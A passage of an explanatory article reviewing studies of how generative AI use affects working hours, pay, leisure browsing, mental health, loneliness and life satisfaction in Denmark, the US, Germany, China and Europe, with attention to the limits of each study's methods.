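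The Danish result doesn't necessarily contradict the American one. Denmark's tax authorities compile the records of hours, which may miss unpaid evening work that a diary would include. The Danish comparison would also miss much of the change if AI led everyone in an occupation to work longer, whether or not they used it. But it avoids the main weakness of exposure scores, which can lead researchers to attribute to AI the effects of anything else that happens in the same occupations.

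Danish workers did not get shorter hours for the time they saved, and most did not get higher pay. Almost 98% of users said that chatbots had not affected their earnings. But earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for users who changed occupation than for other workers, though people often change jobs for better pay. The rest of the gain may have gone to employers and customers, or the time savings may have been smaller than users believed.

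### Why saved time may become leisure at home

Blank and colleagues found a different pattern outside work. They tracked browsing on the home computers of more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. Households that adopted ChatGPT spent much more time on leisure sites, while their time on productive tasks, such as studying or looking for a job, stayed the same even when counting time on ChatGPT itself.

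Losing a job may lead someone both to start using ChatGPT and to spend more time online. To separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of events like job loss, the researchers scored each household by how far ChatGPT could have replaced the sites it visited in 2021, and used the score to predict who would adopt ChatGPT. They estimate that adoption more than quadrupled leisure browsing. However, a household one standard deviation higher on the score was only 2.5 percentage points more likely to adopt ChatGPT, so the method multiplies the differences in browsing between households, and any error in them, roughly 40 times (1 ÷ 0.025).

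Households spent as much time on productive browsing as before, so the extra leisure can't have come from there. Blank and colleagues infer that households got more done in that time, which let them relax more. But some of the new leisure may have replaced television or phone use, which they did not observe.

Even so, there are good reasons to expect people to use time saved at home and at work differently. A parent who finishes a school application early can keep the rest of the evening, because there is only one application to write. An employee is usually paid for a fixed number of hours, so if she finishes a report at three o'clock, she will start on something else, even if nobody pressures her. Colleagues may then come to expect the faster pace, as they did at the technology company, and the extra work becomes part of her job.

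Working hours are therefore also a poor measure of strain. The Danish records would not show longer hours for the insurance employee whose manager doubled the number of letters expected of her.

### Longer hours without worse health

The American diaries suggest longer working hours in AI-exposed occupations, while the German panel shows no damage to mental health. The findings come from different countries, but both could be true of the same workers.

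One reason is that, as Jiang and colleagues found, exposure to generative AI was linked to longer hours only in occupations where the usual week was under 45 hours. Three more hours are less likely to harm someone who works 33 hours than someone who works 55, and a part-time worker may want the extra pay.

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Mental Health of Manufacturing Workers* uses Chinese survey data from 2018 and reports that AI was associated with more overtime but better mental health. A better working environment explained part of the benefit, and low-skilled workers gained most. In terms of the job demands–resources model, better conditions outweighed the extra demand. The survey covered factory workers at a single point in time, and an office worker using a chatbot may get the overtime without the better environment.

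Health surveys may also miss the harm, since neither the German panel nor the diaries included a burnout scale. Job satisfaction fell slightly in both the American reviews and the earlier German version, which might be an early sign of strain but might not lead to anything worse.

The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports more recent national data from a March 2026 survey, in which 55% of workers had used AI in their jobs. Among those who had used it in the previous week, 56% had saved two hours or less, 30% had saved three hours or more, and 13% had saved nothing or lost time. Most people therefore have little saved time for an employer to take. These savings are well below the 11 hours a week in the survey on botsitting and the nearly seven hours that scientists reported.

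Bather, Cuevas and colleagues (2026), in *Associations of artificial intelligence use at work with psychological distress*, analysed data on 6,238 workers from the same Census survey. Moderate to severe distress, which covers symptoms of anxiety and depression, affected 7.7% of AI users and 7.3% of other workers, a difference that chance could easily explain. People who used AI for more kinds of task were slightly more satisfied with their lives but also lonelier. For each additional standard deviation in the number of kinds of task, life satisfaction was 0.11 standard deviations higher and loneliness was 13% more common.

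The link between AI use and loneliness was clear only after the researchers adjusted for income and education. Of the AI users, 42% had a household income of at least $150,000, compared with 17% of other workers, and richer people were less lonely. The unadjusted figures therefore hid most of the difference in loneliness. Because the researchers surveyed people only once, they can't tell whether AI reduces contact with colleagues or appeals to people who already work alone.

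European data show the opposite pattern for life satisfaction. *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit*, a study of more than 8,000 employees in 27 countries, links exposure to AI at work with slightly lower life satisfaction and financial security. Its results do not support the idea that AI causes this by acting as a threatening job demand. The two surveys probably measured different experiences. The American questions were about tasks people had used AI for, such as writing or looking up information, while the European measure of exposure also included software that assigns work and tracks employees.
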